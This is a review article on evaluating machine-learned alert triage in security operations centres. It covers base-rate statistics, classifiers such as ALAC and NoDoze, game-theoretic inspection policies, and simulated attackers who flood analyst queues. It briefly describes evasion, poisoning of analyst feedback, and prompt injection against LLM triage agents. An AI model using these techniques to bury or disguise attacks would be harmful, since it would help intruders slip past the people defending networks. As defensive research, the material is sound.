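# Testing and Assurance of Machine-Learned Alert Triage in Security Operations Centres

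## Alert triage and the ways a learned system can fail

A security operations centre (SOC) is the team that watches an organisation's computers and networks for intrusions and responds to them. Nobody can read all the raw logs of a large network, so the team relies on detection tools, which compare activity with suspicious patterns and raise an alert at each match. There are also too many alerts to read. *Carbon Filter* (2025) reports that some customers of endpoint products, which monitor individual laptops and servers, face tens of millions a day. The paper describes an automated filter that thousands of such customers already use.

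Triage is the first decision on whether to close an alert, rank it against the others, or escalate it to a human analyst or a deeper investigation. In many centres, machine learning now makes or shapes that decision. Attackers have a stake in the outcome because an attack can continue undisturbed if all its alerts are closed. They also produce much of the data used to make the decision, such as the web requests, login attempts and file names recorded in the logs.

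### The path of one alert

In November 2021 an attacker got into a database server at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications (NCSA), a research computing centre at the University of Illinois, through a username that had no password. In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues reconstruct the attack from the centre's records. The attacker connected at 03:42 and downloaded three files two minutes later. Neither step raised an alert. The first alert came at 03:44, when the server scanned 250 outside machines within five seconds and triggered a rule in Zeek, a widely used open-source network monitor.

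An alert travels from the detector to the SIEM (security information and event management system), where a centre collects and searches its logs and alerts. Software usually processes alerts on the way. *Automated Alert Classification and Triage (AACT)* (Turcotte, Labrèche and Paquette, 2025) describes the usual stages: converting alerts to a common format, dropping redundant ones, grouping those that belong to the same attack, and ranking the rest by severity. The analyst then opens a short record. At Sophos, the security firm whose workflow the paper studies, this record lists the detector and rule that fired, the time, a severity score, the users and machines involved, and links to the underlying log events.

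A first-line, or tier 1, analyst opens it. The survey *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual division of labour, in which tier 1 does the initial triage, tier 2 investigates incidents, and tier 3 does forensic work and hunts for threats that no tool has flagged. At NCSA an analyst recognised the intrusion at 07:11, almost three and a half hours after the first alert, and cut the server off. By then the attack had set off 1,101 alerts.

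If the analyst had closed the alerts, probably nothing more would have happened. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) points out that a closed alert may get no further review. At Sophos, any alert that analysts leave out of an investigation immediately gets the label "benign". Closing an alert therefore removes it from view and also creates a record that somebody may later use to train a model or as ground truth, the labels that a test treats as correct.

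A wrongful closure is the closing of an alert that a real attack caused. It does not necessarily hide the attack. The database break-in raised 1,101 alerts, and analysts needed only one of them to find it. But in the same records, cryptocurrency mining from an internal account raised only one relevant alert, on a day with 24,921 alerts in all. Closing that alert would have produced a lost attack, meaning one that a tool detected but that has no alerts left in the queue.

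### Three kinds of learned triage

The most direct approach is to train a classifier on analysts' past decisions. For each alert, AACT, the Sophos system, looks up how often analysts investigated alerts of the same category over the past day, week and month, both in that customer's network and across all customers. It does the same for the users and machines named in the alert. A model built from many small decision trees uses these rates and a few other features to estimate the probability that an analyst would open an investigation. If the probability is below a threshold, the system closes the alert before anyone sees it. Analysts receive the remaining alerts ranked. A higher threshold saves analysts more work but also closes more alerts about real attacks. The model predicts what an analyst would do, not whether an attack took place. If analysts habitually dismiss some kind of alert,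 the model will learn to do the same, and Turcotte and colleagues list analysts' labelling mistakes as a limitation.

Other designers treat triage as a series of decisions made with limited staff time and use reinforcement learning, in which software tries actions, receives a score and adjusts its policy to score better. The policy it learns therefore depends heavily on how the score is defined. In *Two Can Play That Game* (2018), the score depended only on the number of waiting alerts, regardless of which were attacks. There was no penalty for up to 1,175 waiting alerts, which meant an average wait of about an hour at the centre studied. The penalty then rose linearly to its maximum at 4,350 alerts, or an average wait of four hours, beyond which the operators considered the wait unacceptable. *Finding Needles in a Moving Haystack* (2019) trained a policy for choosing which alerts to investigate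 against an attacker who adapts to the defender's priorities. *Constraint-Aware Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning and Unsupervised Anomaly Detection for Security Operations* (Ghifiardi and Rachman, 2026) evaluated a learned policy under a cap on the fraction of escalated alerts that turn out to be benign.

The newest kind is the language-model agent, which reads the alert, looks things up and then gives a verdict. In *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts* (Eilertsen, Mavroeidis and Grov, 2026), the model gets an overview of the available logs, picks from a set of prepared queries, extracts evidence from the results and decides. Its verdicts were significantly more accurate with this workflow than without it. Tsegai and colleagues gave their agents more freedom to search a live SIEM, following an address or a username from one record to the next, and to decide when they have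 enough evidence. *CORTEX* (2025) divides the work among several agents whose roles mirror those of human analysts. Unlike a classifier such as AACT, which computes the same features for every alert, an agent selects its own evidence, so it can fail by looking in the wrong place or stopping too soon. It also reads free text, some of which the attacker wrote.

### What one centre's alerts contained

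SOCs rarely disclose their alerts, so the NCSA records are valuable for much more than studying the one break-in. Yang and colleagues (USENIX Security, 2024) obtained 115.6 million alerts that the centre's network monitoring raised over 1,329 days between April 2018 and July 2022. They compared these with the centre's forensic reports on 227 successful attacks since 2002, 11 of which fell within the alert period. The SOC's nine members look after thousands of servers and more than 17,000 users. The SOC received an average of 134,738 alerts a day up to August 2020 and 24,965 a day from December 2020, when its rules were better tuned.

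For the later period the researchers sorted all 14.4 million alerts by cause.

| Cause | Alerts | Share | How the researchers identified it |
|---|---|---|---|
| True attack: the attacker got in or did damage | 1,114 | 0.01% | Addresses and dates in the forensic reports |
| Attack attempt: the attacker tried and failed | 3,948,645 | 27% | Alerts that the centre's automatic blocker acted on, minus those with a legitimate cause |
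| Benign trigger: the rule matched correctly, the cause was legitimate | 7,057,012 | 49% | Cautious rules written with two of the centre's analysts |
| Unknown | 3,422,763 | 24% | No clear evidence either way |

Benign triggers included scheduled vulnerability scans, hired penetration testers, old machines with weak encryption, and 2.5 million notices of logging failures. When analysts in interviews mention false alarms, they usually mean these. Most models train on two labels, "malicious" and "benign", and neither the benign triggers nor the failed attempts fit them. For example, a failed password-guessing run is hostile, but an analyst gains nothing from opening the alert.

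The base rate, the share of alerts that come from real attacks, is 0.01%, but this figure is less reliable than its frequent citation suggests. Only three true attacks fell in the later period, and the database break-in alone supplied 1,101 of the 1,114 alerts. Without that break-in, the count would be 13 in 14.4 million, or about one in 1.1 million. The unexplained quarter may also include attacks that nobody found. The figures come from one research network, much of it deliberately open to outside users, and include no alerts from endpoint tools. Even with these limitations, they show that real attacks are at most a tiny share of the queue.

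Four of the 11 attacks raised no relevant network alert. Users noticed two of them, and other parties or tools found the other two. No triage system could have caught these four from the alerts in this data set, so a triage score does not reflect attacks that raised no relevant alert.

### Measures and the base rate

Suppose 5 out of 50,000 alerts come from real attacks, which is the NCSA rate. A model escalates 99% of the real alerts and 1% of the benign ones, so its false-positive rate is 1%. On average, it escalates 4.95 real alerts and about 500 benign ones, or about 505 in all. The table compares the model with a rule that closes every alert unread.

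| Measure | Meaning | The model | Closing everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | Share of real-attack alerts that get escalated | 99% | 0% |
| False-negative rate | Share of real-attack alerts that get closed | 1% | 100% |
| Precision | Share of escalated alerts that come from real attacks | about 1% | undefined |
| Negative predictive value | Share of closed alerts that really are benign | 99.9999% | 99.99% |
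| Share escalated | Share of all alerts sent to an analyst | 1% | 0% |
| Accuracy | Share of all decisions that are correct | 99% | 99.99% |

When real attacks are rare, a rule that dismisses every alert can be more accurate than a good model. Rapid7 (2025), a security vendor, advertised 99.93% accuracy for its alert triage. Without the base rate and recall, a buyer cannot tell whether that figure is excellent or slightly worse than dismissing every alert.

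The low precision has a classic explanation. Axelsson, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, published in 2000, applied Bayes' theorem to intrusion detectors. Write $p$ for the base rate, $r$ for recall and $f$ for the false-positive rate. The chance that a flagged event is a real attack, which is the same thing as precision, is

$$P(\text{attack}\mid\text{flag})=\frac{p\,r}{p\,r+(1-p)\,f}$$

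When $p$ is very small, $1-p$ is almost 1, and false positives dominate the sum. Axelsson imagined a small site with a million log records a day and two intrusions, each touching ten records, so that $p$ is 2 in 100,000. Even a detector with perfect recall ($r=1$) would need a false-positive rate as low as 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. If recall falls to 70%, that share drops only to 58%. If instead the false-positive rate rises to 1 in 1,000, with recall still at 1, the share falls to about 2%. The false-positive rate therefore limits what a detector can do far more than recall does.

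How much this should worry a SOC depends on its analysts. Axelsson held that operators lose faith in an alarm that is wrong half the time, but his evidence came from power stations, mills and ships because nobody had run the experiment with intrusion detection. The problem is also less serious for triage than for detection. A model that cuts 50,000 alerts to 505 has removed 99% of the reading, and if the alert budget (the number analysts can handle in a day) covers 505, they will find nearly every real attack among them. At NCSA, some 13,800 alerts a day remained after automatic blocking, and 1% of that is about 138, a heavy but conceivable load for a staff of nine. It is doubtful that a model could reach 1% there, because half of the benign-looking queue is activity that correctly matched a rule for suspicious behaviour and another large part was hostile.

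Axelsson also calculated the negative predictive value, the probability that an event without an alarm is harmless, and saw no cause for concern because it stays near 1 whatever the detection rate. That should be unsettling when a system closes alerts. The measure seems like the number a manager would want, since it gives the share of closed alerts that are benign, but at low base rates it barely falls when the system closes real alerts, the failure that matters most. In the example, a model that misses four of the five real alerts still scores 99.992%.

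Precision alone can mislead in the same way. The policy that Ghifiardi and Rachman tested escalated no benign alerts across its 298 top-ranked groups of similar alerts, but its recall at that setting was below 30%, because those groups held at most 11,042 alerts and the test set contained about 37,000 threats.

Test sets rarely have a base rate close to NCSA's. In the Sophos data, analysts had investigated 13% of the alerts. Attacks caused 18% of the alerts in the benchmark of Tsegai and colleagues, and analysts had marked about half of those used by Ghifiardi and Rachman as threats. The model in the example, with its 99% recall and 1% false-positive rate, would have a precision of 94%, 96% and 99% on these three sets, compared with 1% at NCSA. The base rates differ partly because of upstream filtering and partly because people count different things as positives. Alerts that an analyst thought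 worth investigating are much more common than proven compromises. If the alerts themselves are alike, recall and the false-positive rate stay the same when the base rate changes, but precision does not.

### Four routes for an attacker

An attacker can also cause these errors deliberately. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's taxonomy, includes evasion, poisoning and indirect prompt injection among the attacks it classifies. Flooding targets the people who act on the model's output.

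- **Evasion** means changing an attack's visible traces so that a trained model misjudges it.
- **Flooding** means raising many alerts on purpose, to exhaust the analysts or bury the one alert that matters.
- **Poisoning** means corrupting the data or the analyst feedback from which a model learns.
- **Prompt injection** means planting text in data that a language model will read, in order to change what the model does or concludes.

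Flooding and poisoning are both old ideas. *RADAMS* (2021) calls flooding an informational denial-of-service attack, and the NCSA reports describe intrusions that went unnoticed for long periods because the attackers had distracted the SOC with a barrage of traffic. By 2000, Axelsson had mentioned the risk of poisoning, in which an attacker teaches a self-learning detector that illegitimate activity is normal.

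All four get worse with an adaptive attacker, one who sees some result of each attempt and adjusts the next. Recall measured on recorded attacks is an average over what past attackers happened to do. If that recall is 99%, an adaptive attacker looks for the 1% of attacks whose alerts the model closes and repeats them, so the high average offers little protection.

### What would justify relying on such a system

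An assurance argument consists of a claim about a system, the evidence for it, and the reasoning that connects the two. A SOC might claim that its model wrongly closes fewer than one in a hundred alerts from real attacks. The evidence might be a test in which the model escalated 99% of the attack alerts. The reasoning must show that the test alerts resemble the centre's own, that the labels are right, that the model has not changed since the test, and that attackers who know about the model will not do much better than those in the test. A critic can accept the 99% figure and still reject the argument at any of these steps.

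The labels are a good place to start. In Ghifiardi and Rachman's data, a single field, the category the SIEM had already assigned to each alert, separated threats from benign alerts almost perfectly. They recommend an audit before any production use, because past analyst verdicts may have shaped those categories. If so, a high score partly measures agreement with the centre's past verdicts. Checking closed alerts by hand gives more independent evidence, but attacks are so rare that even a very large sample may contain none.

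Ndichu and colleagues graded the evidence in 87 core studies of alert screening by where it came from. The top tier contains results from production systems or the field, the middle tier contains results from public benchmarks and simulations with explicit threat scenarios, and the bottom tier contains results from limited or synthetic data. Only a small subset of the studies reached the top tier. The grades reflect a study's setting, not its quality. Field results are also limited because they show how a system performed against the attackers it happened to face, few of whom may have known that a model was screening the alerts they triggered.

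## 2000 to 2019: the first learned filters and the shortage of reliable test data

By 2000 many organisations ran intrusion detectors that compared network traffic with a list of known attack patterns, or signatures. Around 2001, programs began to circulate that read a detector's published signatures and sent out harmless traffic matching one after another, often under forged addresses. The resulting alerts filled the analysts' screens and could hide a real intrusion.

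These tools showed that a detector's false-alarm rate also depends on the attacker, who can raise it with little effort while analysts read no faster. How many intruders used them is unclear, and many may not have needed to. According to slides from the Technical University Vienna (2004), administrators often ignored alerts anyway, because there were too many and too many were irrelevant. The first learned filters were built to deal with this everyday excess, not deliberate flooding.

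### A filter that learned from the analyst

Pietraszek (2004), who worked at IBM's Zurich laboratory, proposed training a classifier on the labels that analysts give to alerts as they work, in *Using Adaptive Alert Classification to Reduce False Positives in Intrusion Detection*. Pietraszek called the system ALAC, for Adaptive Learner for Alert Classification. Ohya, Miyaji and colleagues (2004) published a similar idea in Japan, in *A Technique to Reduce False Positives of Network IDS with Machine Learning*. Pietraszek's doctoral dissertation, *Alert Classification to Reduce False Positives in Intrusion Detection* (2006), gives the fullest account of ALAC's tests.

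ALAC starts from alerts that an analyst has marked as true or false. For each alert, the software records which part of the network the addresses belong to, what operating system a known machine runs, how many similar alerts there were in the past minute, five minutes and half hour, and how many recent alerts it classed as intrusions. A rule learner called RIPPER then searches for if-then rules that reproduce the analyst's labels. Pietraszek wanted rules that an analyst could read and check, and therefore ruled out neural networks. One learned rule classed an alert as false if there had been other alerts with the same signature and other alerts against the same machine in the past minute, but no alerts classed as intrusions.

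Missing an attack usually does more harm than reading a false alarm, so Pietraszek gave each true alert fifty times the weight of a false one in training. He chose that figure by judgement because nobody had supplied real figures for the harm from each kind of error. When the weighted accuracy on new alerts fell below a set level, the software relearned its rules from all the examples so far.

In "recommender" mode, ALAC only suggests a label, and the analyst still reads every alert. In "agent" mode, it discards alerts that it classes as false with at least 90% confidence, except for a random sample that it sends to the analyst (a quarter of them in the results below). Without this sample, if the filter began to class everything as false, no analyst would see the discarded alerts and no corrected labels would reach the training data.

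An attacker could still exploit the rule about recent alerts by first raising a few harmless alerts of the right kind against a machine. These would satisfy the rule's conditions, and ALAC might then discard the alert for a real attack with the same signature. Pietraszek did not test this. He replayed recorded alerts in their original order, so none of the attackers was responding to the filter.

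### The data behind the results

Pietraszek used three sources of alerts, and the results became less flattering as the data became more realistic.

| | DARPA 1999 | Corporate network | Ten IBM customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts | about 60,000 | about 50,000 | 7,694 to 142,295 each |
| Source of the labels | a list of the simulated attacks | Pietraszek's own judgement | incidents reported by working analysts |
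| True alerts classed as false | 2.6% | 0.65% | 0.4% to 38% |
| False alerts classed as true | 2.5% | 13% | 2% to 89% |
| False alerts that ALAC discarded | over 60% | over 38% | none (recommender mode) |

The first source, and the only public one, came from the evaluations of intrusion detectors that MIT's Lincoln Laboratory ran in 1998 and 1999 for DARPA, the US defence research agency. For the 1999 data, the laboratory simulated the network of a fictitious military base for five weeks and kept a list of the attacks. Pietraszek ran Snort, an open-source signature detector, over the recorded traffic and labelled an alert as true if its addresses and time matched an attack on the list.

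McHugh criticised these evaluations in *Testing Intrusion Detection Systems* (2000). He objected that the evaluators had released little about how they validated their data, and that some of their methods may have biased the results. He questioned how the laboratory had generated the attacks and background traffic, whether there was enough data to train anomaly detectors, and how the evaluators had classified the attacks and plotted detections against false alarms.

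Pietraszek still used the data because he knew of no other public set on which others could reproduce his results. He argued that several of McHugh's objections did not affect an alert filter, since he had used neither the official training and test split nor the official scoring. Public collections of alerts have since appeared, and Ndichu, Ban and colleagues (2026) used one of them, AIT-ADS, to test a method for updating an alert-screening model.

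The objection to the background traffic applies to triage, perhaps with more force than to signature-based detection. Snort's signatures do not depend on the simulated traffic, but a filter learns from the false alarms that this traffic sets off, and these may be unnaturally regular. Pietraszek checked that his rules seldom used source addresses, one of the places where other researchers had found traces of the simulation. He could not say whether such traces also affected the counts of recent alerts, which clearly improved accuracy on the DARPA data but made little difference on the corporate network. He attributed this difference to the corporate alerts being easy to classify without the counts. That may be right, but the same pattern would appear if the counts had partly picked up traces of the simulation.

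About half of the misclassified true alerts in the table's first two data sets still reached an analyst, so ALAC discarded a little over 1% of true alerts unread in the DARPA data and about 0.3% in the corporate data. The published rates are shares of alerts, so they do not measure how many attacks ALAC missed. A wide network scan could trigger thousands of alerts, and Pietraszek ignored which alerts belonged to which attack when he scored the system.

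The IBM alerts came from a SOC that the company ran for paying customers. Across 20 customers in the second half of 2005, the SOC averaged 3,896 alerts per customer per day, of which 12 were true. That is a base rate of 0.31%, compared with 24% for the other two sources together. Pietraszek's tests used one month of data from ten of these customers, after a separate clustering step had removed 25% to 80% of each customer's alerts.

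Pietraszek blamed much of the poor performance on the labels. Once analysts had reported an infected machine to the customer, they had little reason to tag its later alerts, so identical alerts could have opposite labels. For one customer, 99% of the true alerts belonged to groups with the same addresses and signature but conflicting labels. Labelling does not explain everything, because the two customers with the highest miss rates, 38% and 32%, were not among the four he singled out for inconsistent labels. He also suspected that some of the system's settings were wrong.

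He tried a version that combined a strict classifier with a lenient one and left the alert to an analyst whenever the two disagreed. This lowered the cost of errors per classified alert for nine of the ten customers. For the tenth, the miss rate among the alerts it classified rose from 38% to 57%.

### The closed-world problem

*Outside the Closed World* (Sommer and Paxson, 2010) gave a more general explanation of why machine learning does badly in this field. It covers anomaly detection, in which software learns a profile of normal activity and flags whatever deviates from it. Machine learning is good at recognising things similar to what it has already seen, but an anomaly detector has to find attacks unlike any it has seen. That works only in a closed world, where the training examples cover everything normal and anything else must be hostile, and real network traffic is far too varied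 for that.

Their other objections were that mistakes have unusually serious consequences in intrusion detection, that good test data is scarce, and that attackers adapt. They also described a "semantic gap", meaning that an operator can know that something is unusual without knowing what happened or what to do about it. They were making an argument about the field and did not run a test against an attacker.

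Alert triage avoids some of these problems, because a filter such as ALAC has examples of both classes and alerts are a narrower kind of input than raw traffic. Lecture slides from Stanford University that draw on the paper recommend something close to triage: a smaller scope, classification rather than outlier detection, and further processing of the alerts. Triage still has to deal with the consequences of errors, the lack of data and an opponent who adapts.

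The closed-world assumption also affects the labels. In the IBM data, any alert that analysts had not tied to an incident counted as false, which amounts to assuming that they had found every attack. Sophos labels its alerts in much the same way today.

RIPPER learns rules for one class and puts everything else in the other, so the choice of class can determine what happens to a new kind of attack. If the rules describe attacks, an unfamiliar attack matches none of them and is classed as a false alarm. If they describe false alarms, it goes to an analyst. Pietraszek compared the two approaches and found that rules for false alarms did better when missed attacks were penalised heavily. Some of the false-alarm rules were worryingly broad. One dismissed every alert from an internal machine whose operating system was listed as "other".

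Larger datasets still left the accuracy of labels uncertain. In *Exploiting Time and Subject Locality for Fast, Efficient, and Understandable Alert Triage* (2017), Kavaler, Hudson and Bierma studied 610,757 alerts that analysts at Sandia National Laboratories had either closed or promoted for further attention. They treated every label as correct but acknowledged that some might be wrong, and they offered the anonymised data to other researchers.

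Alerts on one subject tended to arrive in bursts that all received the same label. In the simplest practical model, an analyst labels every second alert on a subject and the software copies that label to the next one. The model reportedly identified 97.18% of promoted alerts for half the work, but that score includes the alerts that analysts labelled themselves, which are correct by definition. The model wrongly closed 883 promoted alerts. If about half of the 31,349 promoted alerts received a copied label, it missed around 5.6% of those it decided. As with ALAC, the scores come from past alerts, and the people who caused them had no reason to game the model. Someone who knew about the model could trigger a harmless alert first and hope that the software would copy its label to the attack.

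### Scoring an alert by its history

Hassan, Guo and colleagues (2019) relied much less on analysts' labels in *NODOZE*. Their system, NoDoze, scores an alert by how rare the chain of causally linked events around it is. In their main example, ransomware and a technical-support tool triggered similar alerts by each making an unusual connection to another machine in the same company, but the surrounding events differed. The ransomware had arrived in a download from an unfamiliar website and went on to encrypt files, while the support tool had run routine diagnostic commands.

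NoDoze uses operating-system logs to trace what led to an alert and what followed from it. Each event $\varepsilon$ consists of a source, such as a program, doing something to a destination, such as a file or a network address. From past logs across the organisation, NoDoze calculates how usual that event is:

$$M(\varepsilon)=\frac{\text{times this exact event occurred}}{\text{times this source did the same thing to any destination}}$$

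The anomaly score of a chain of $l$ events is then

$$A=1-\prod_{i=1}^{l} \text{in}_i \cdot M(\varepsilon_i)\cdot \text{out}_i\cdot\alpha$$

Here $\text{in}_i$ and $\text{out}_i$ are weights for how ordinary the source and destination are, and $\alpha$ corrects for the tendency of longer chains to score higher. Because the formula multiplies the terms, one very rare event is enough to produce a high score. Without the weights and the correction, three events with $M=0.9$ score 0.27. If one of them has $M=0.001$ instead, the score is above 0.999.

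The researchers tested NoDoze on 191 computers at NEC Labs America over five days. A commercial detector raised 364 alerts, of which 314 were false and 50 came from attacks the researchers had staged. At a threshold that kept all 50 real alerts, NoDoze removed 84% of the false alarms. The researchers estimated that this saved about 90 hours of work, assuming 20 minutes to investigate each false alarm, but they did not time any analysts.

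NoDoze chose its threshold using the same alerts on which it reported its perfect detection rate, so that rate is weaker evidence than it looks. Even with a threshold fixed beforehand, catching 50 out of 50 would be compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 6%, at 95% confidence. NoDoze did make progress on the semantic gap. For the ransomware attack, it cut the graph of related events an analyst would have to examine from 5,948 nodes to 19.

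The staged attacks followed fixed plans, but one was designed to distract the analysts. An employee stealing app designs ran a script that also started spurious processes to set off false alerts and gain time. NoDoze ranked the real alert above the decoys because the decoys did common things, such as compiling code. The test was very small, with three false alerts and one real one. Harmless but rare decoys would probably have been harder to rank below the real alert.

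Hassan and colleagues assumed that every real attack includes at least one unusual event before or after its alert. They excluded mimicry, in which an attacker uses only steps that are normal in the organisation, and considered it a problem for the underlying detector. To guard against an attacker who repeats an event until it looks common, NoDoze counts the same event at most once per computer per day. This would slow such an attacker down, but a patient one, or one with access to many computers, could still raise the count. The experiments did not include an attacker who tried to do this.

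Slow analysis was another obstacle. On a single machine, tracing the logs and scoring the result took up to 200 seconds for 95% of the alerts. *Carbon Filter*, which shares an author with NoDoze, cites delays of over a minute per alert as a drawback of this kind of analysis.

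## 2019 and 2020: attackers who choose attacks and timing to defeat the queue

The tests described so far used attacks taken from old records or attackers that followed a fixed plan. Between 2018 and 2020, two research groups ran simulations in which the attacker also had a learning algorithm. One group asked which attacks would get past analysts who can inspect only a small share of their alerts. The other asked whether an attacker could overload the analysts by sending extra alerts at the right moments.

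### Why it pays to inspect at random

Suppose a defender has time to inspect only one of two types of alert. If nobody inspects the alert, the defender loses 10 to an attack that raises the first type and 6 to an attack that raises the second. If the defender always inspects the first type because the potential loss is larger, an attacker who knows this will use the second attack, and the defender will lose 6 every time.

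The defender does better by choosing at random. If the defender inspects the first type with probability $p$, the first attack costs $10(1-p)$ on average and the second costs $6p$. The attacker will pick the larger of the two, so the defender should make them equal:

$$10(1-p)=6p \quad\Rightarrow\quad p=0.625$$

The expected loss is then 3.75 whichever attack the attacker chooses. A fair coin would give an expected loss of 5, because the attacker would always choose the first attack. An attacker gains nothing from knowing that $p$ is 0.625, as long as the outcome of each draw stays secret until the attack is under way.

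Laszka, Vorobeychik and colleagues had already treated triage as a game in *A Game-Theoretic Approach for Alert Prioritization* (2017). Their method, GAIN, ranked the alert types and inspected every alert of one type before starting the next. It fixed the ranking before anyone knew how many alerts had arrived. It also covered only a single round, so it did not account for an attacker who adapts between rounds.

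### A game with two budgets

In *Finding Needles in a Moving Haystack*, Tong, Laszka and colleagues built a game with many rounds between an attacker and a defender. Each round represented half an hour in their experiments. In each round, ordinary activity first raises some false alerts. The attacker looks at these and launches one or more attacks from a fixed list, which raise further alerts. The defender then decides how many alerts of each type to inspect. Each attack takes effort and each inspection takes time, and the effort and time available in each round are limited.

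The attacker knows much more than the defender. He sees how many alerts of each type are waiting and which of them his own attacks raised. He also knows the probabilities in the defender's policy and what the defender inspected in earlier rounds, but not the result of the current random draw. The defender sees only the number of waiting alerts of each type and has to assume a budget for the attacker. Tong and colleagues deliberately chose an attacker who knows more than most real attackers would, since a less informed one could only do less damage in this game.

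The game is zero-sum, so the attacker gains what the defender loses. Each attack has a fixed loss, which the defender suffers unless someone stops the attack by inspecting at least one of its alerts in that round. The score therefore counts missed attacks, weighted by the harm they do.

Within a type, the defender picks alerts at random. If $N_t$ alerts of type $t$ are waiting, the attack raised $s_t$ of them and the defender inspects $m_t$, the chance of missing the attack is

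$$P(\text{missed})=\prod_t \binom{N_t-s_t}{m_t}\Big/\binom{N_t}{m_t}$$

In the intrusion experiment, seven types of alert together produced about 91,800 false alerts per half hour, and in one setting the defender could inspect 1,000 alerts. If the defender divides these inspections evenly among the types, a brute-force attack on passwords, which raises 1,230 alerts, has practically no chance of escaping detection. A web attack raises only six, among some 1,600 false alerts of the same type, and escapes 57% of the time. An attack through Heartbleed, a flaw in widely used encryption software, escapes 63% of the time. It also does as much harm in the game as the brute-force attack and takes a sixth of the effort.

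### How the two sides train each other

The two-type example takes one line of algebra, but a policy for the full game has to say what to do for every possible combination of alert counts. Tong and colleagues therefore used a procedure called double oracle. It starts with a simple policy for each side and adds better ones as it finds them:

1. Solve the game using only the policies found so far. The solution is a mixture for each side, such as "use policy A 60% of the time and policy B 40%".
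2. Hold the defender's mixture fixed and train an attacker, by reinforcement learning, to do as much damage as possible against it.
3. Hold the attacker's mixture fixed and train a defender against it in the same way.
4. Add both new policies to the collection and start again. Stop when neither side's new policy does noticeably better than its current mixture.

In the two-type example, the procedure might start with a defender who always inspects the first type and an attacker who always uses the first attack, so the loss is zero. The attacker's best response is to switch to the second attack, which raises the loss to 6. The defender's best response is then to inspect the second type. Both sides now have both options, the solution is the 0.625 mixture, and no further response improves on it. If each side had responded only to the other's latest move, both would have kept switching indefinitely.

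The procedure is not guaranteed to stop in the full game, which has infinitely many possible neural network policies, but in the experiments it usually stopped within 15 rounds. If the learning algorithm overlooks the most damaging attack, the defender's policy will look safer than it is. A learned attacker's failure is therefore much weaker evidence about the policy than its success, which proves that a weakness exists.

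### The intrusion and fraud experiments

For the intrusion experiment, Tong and colleagues used CICIDS2017, a public set of recorded network traffic. Ten desktop computers had produced the ordinary traffic, using software that imitates office users, and five laptops had carried out the attacks. The researchers ran Suricata, an open-source signature detector, over the recordings to see which alerts each attack raised. They multiplied the rate of false alerts by 100 to represent a larger network. They left out one of the eight attack classes because it raised no alerts.

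The second experiment used 284,807 credit-card transactions, fewer than 0.2% of them fraudulent, and a fraud detector that the researchers had trained themselves.

| | Intrusion | Card fraud |
|---|---|---|
| Types of alert | 7 | 3 |
| Types of attack | 7 | 3 |
| Average false alerts per half hour | about 91,800 | 96 |
| Inspections per half hour | 500 to 1,500 | 10 to 30 |
| Advantage of the learned policy | about 50% over an even spread | usually at least 25% over every alternative |
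| Effect of misjudging the attacker's budget | about 5% more loss | under 10% more loss |

Suricata assigns a priority to each type of alert, but inspecting alerts in priority order worked even worse than spreading inspections evenly. The two top-priority types alone had about 48,100 false alerts per half hour, so a defender with 1,000 inspections never reached the rest. Four of the seven attacks raised no alerts of those two types and could continue unseen.

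The main tests used the strong attacker that the policy had trained to resist. The researchers then tried two weaker attackers, one that spread its effort evenly and one that greedily chose the most harmful attacks within its budget. The learned policy still did best in the intrusion experiment. But against the greedy attacker in the fraud experiment, an improved version of GAIN called RIO beat the learned policy by 8% with a small inspection budget and by 13% with a large one. A policy that prepares for the worst attacker can be less effective than others against a simpler one. RIO was more vulnerable to an attacker who planned carefully, which raised its loss by nearly 18% at the larger budget.

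These comparisons are good evidence that a fixed priority order is a poor defence against an attacker who knows it. The percentages are less likely to hold in a real SOC. For example, the researchers drew the number of false alerts in each round from a Poisson distribution, which describes independent events arriving at a steady average rate. With a mean of 7,200 alerts, such a count typically varies by only about 85. A brute-force attack adds 1,230 alerts of that type, so the count alone would reveal the attack. In the Sandia data, by contrast, alerts on one subject tended to come in bursts.

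### A queue with almost no slack

The other group, Shah, Sinha and colleagues, tested a system that was a candidate for use in SOCs run by US defence agencies. In *Two Can Play That Game*, the learned policy decides each hour whether to call in extra analysts. It does not choose which alerts to read.

The regular staff of ten spend 80% of their time on alerts and need 15 seconds for a first look at each one, which comes to 1,920 inspections an hour. Alerts normally arrive at an average of 1,919 an hour. With random arrivals, a fixed inspection time and all the analysts counted as one server, this is what queueing theory calls an M/D/1 queue. Its behaviour depends on the ratio of arrivals to capacity, $\rho = 1{,}919/1{,}920 \approx 0.99948$. The standard formula for the average number of alerts waiting is

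$$L_q=\frac{\rho^2}{2(1-\rho)}=\frac{1{,}919^2}{2\times 1{,}920}\approx 959$$

So about 959 alerts are waiting on average, which means a delay of half an hour, even though the analysts can keep up with the average flow. Arrivals in one hour typically differ from the average by about 44. When too many alerts arrive, the analysts have only one spare inspection an hour to catch up, and when too few arrive, they may run out of alerts and sit idle.

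If an attacker adds two alerts an hour, arrivals rise to 1,921 and exceed capacity. The queue then has no stable average and grows by about one alert an hour for as long as the attack lasts. At that rate, it would take around 20 weeks to grow from 959 to the operators' limit of 4,350. To reach the limit sooner, an attacker has to send many more alerts, and the defender has a reserve to use in response.

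The reserve is 28,800 extra inspections for each two-week staffing period. The policy can use up to 2,400 an hour. It has to use them in blocks of 60 because an extra analyst must stay at least 15 minutes. It had learned when to use them by training against random surges of alerts, with no attacker trying to defeat it.

### An equal budget, then smaller batches

Shah and colleagues trained an attacker, also by reinforcement learning, to make the queue as long as possible. It could see the backlog and how much of the defender's reserve was left. At first it could send 28,800 extra alerts, the same as the defender's number of extra inspections, in batches of 60, the same batch size as the defender's. The table gives the results over 500 simulated two-week periods for each attacker. "Overloaded" means the average time to deal with an alert exceeded four hours.

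| Attacker | Extra alerts | Batch size | Hours overloaded | Other results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal budget, daily limit | 28,800 | 60 | none | never over two hours |
| Equal budget, no daily limit | 28,800 | 60 | none | under two hours 97% of the time |
| 10% more alerts, daily limit | 31,680 | 60 | 22% | reserve ran out |
| Equal budget, daily limit, smaller batches | 28,800 | 30 | 12% | reserve ran out |
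| The same attacker after the defender retrained | 28,800 | 30 | none | under two hours 95% of the time |

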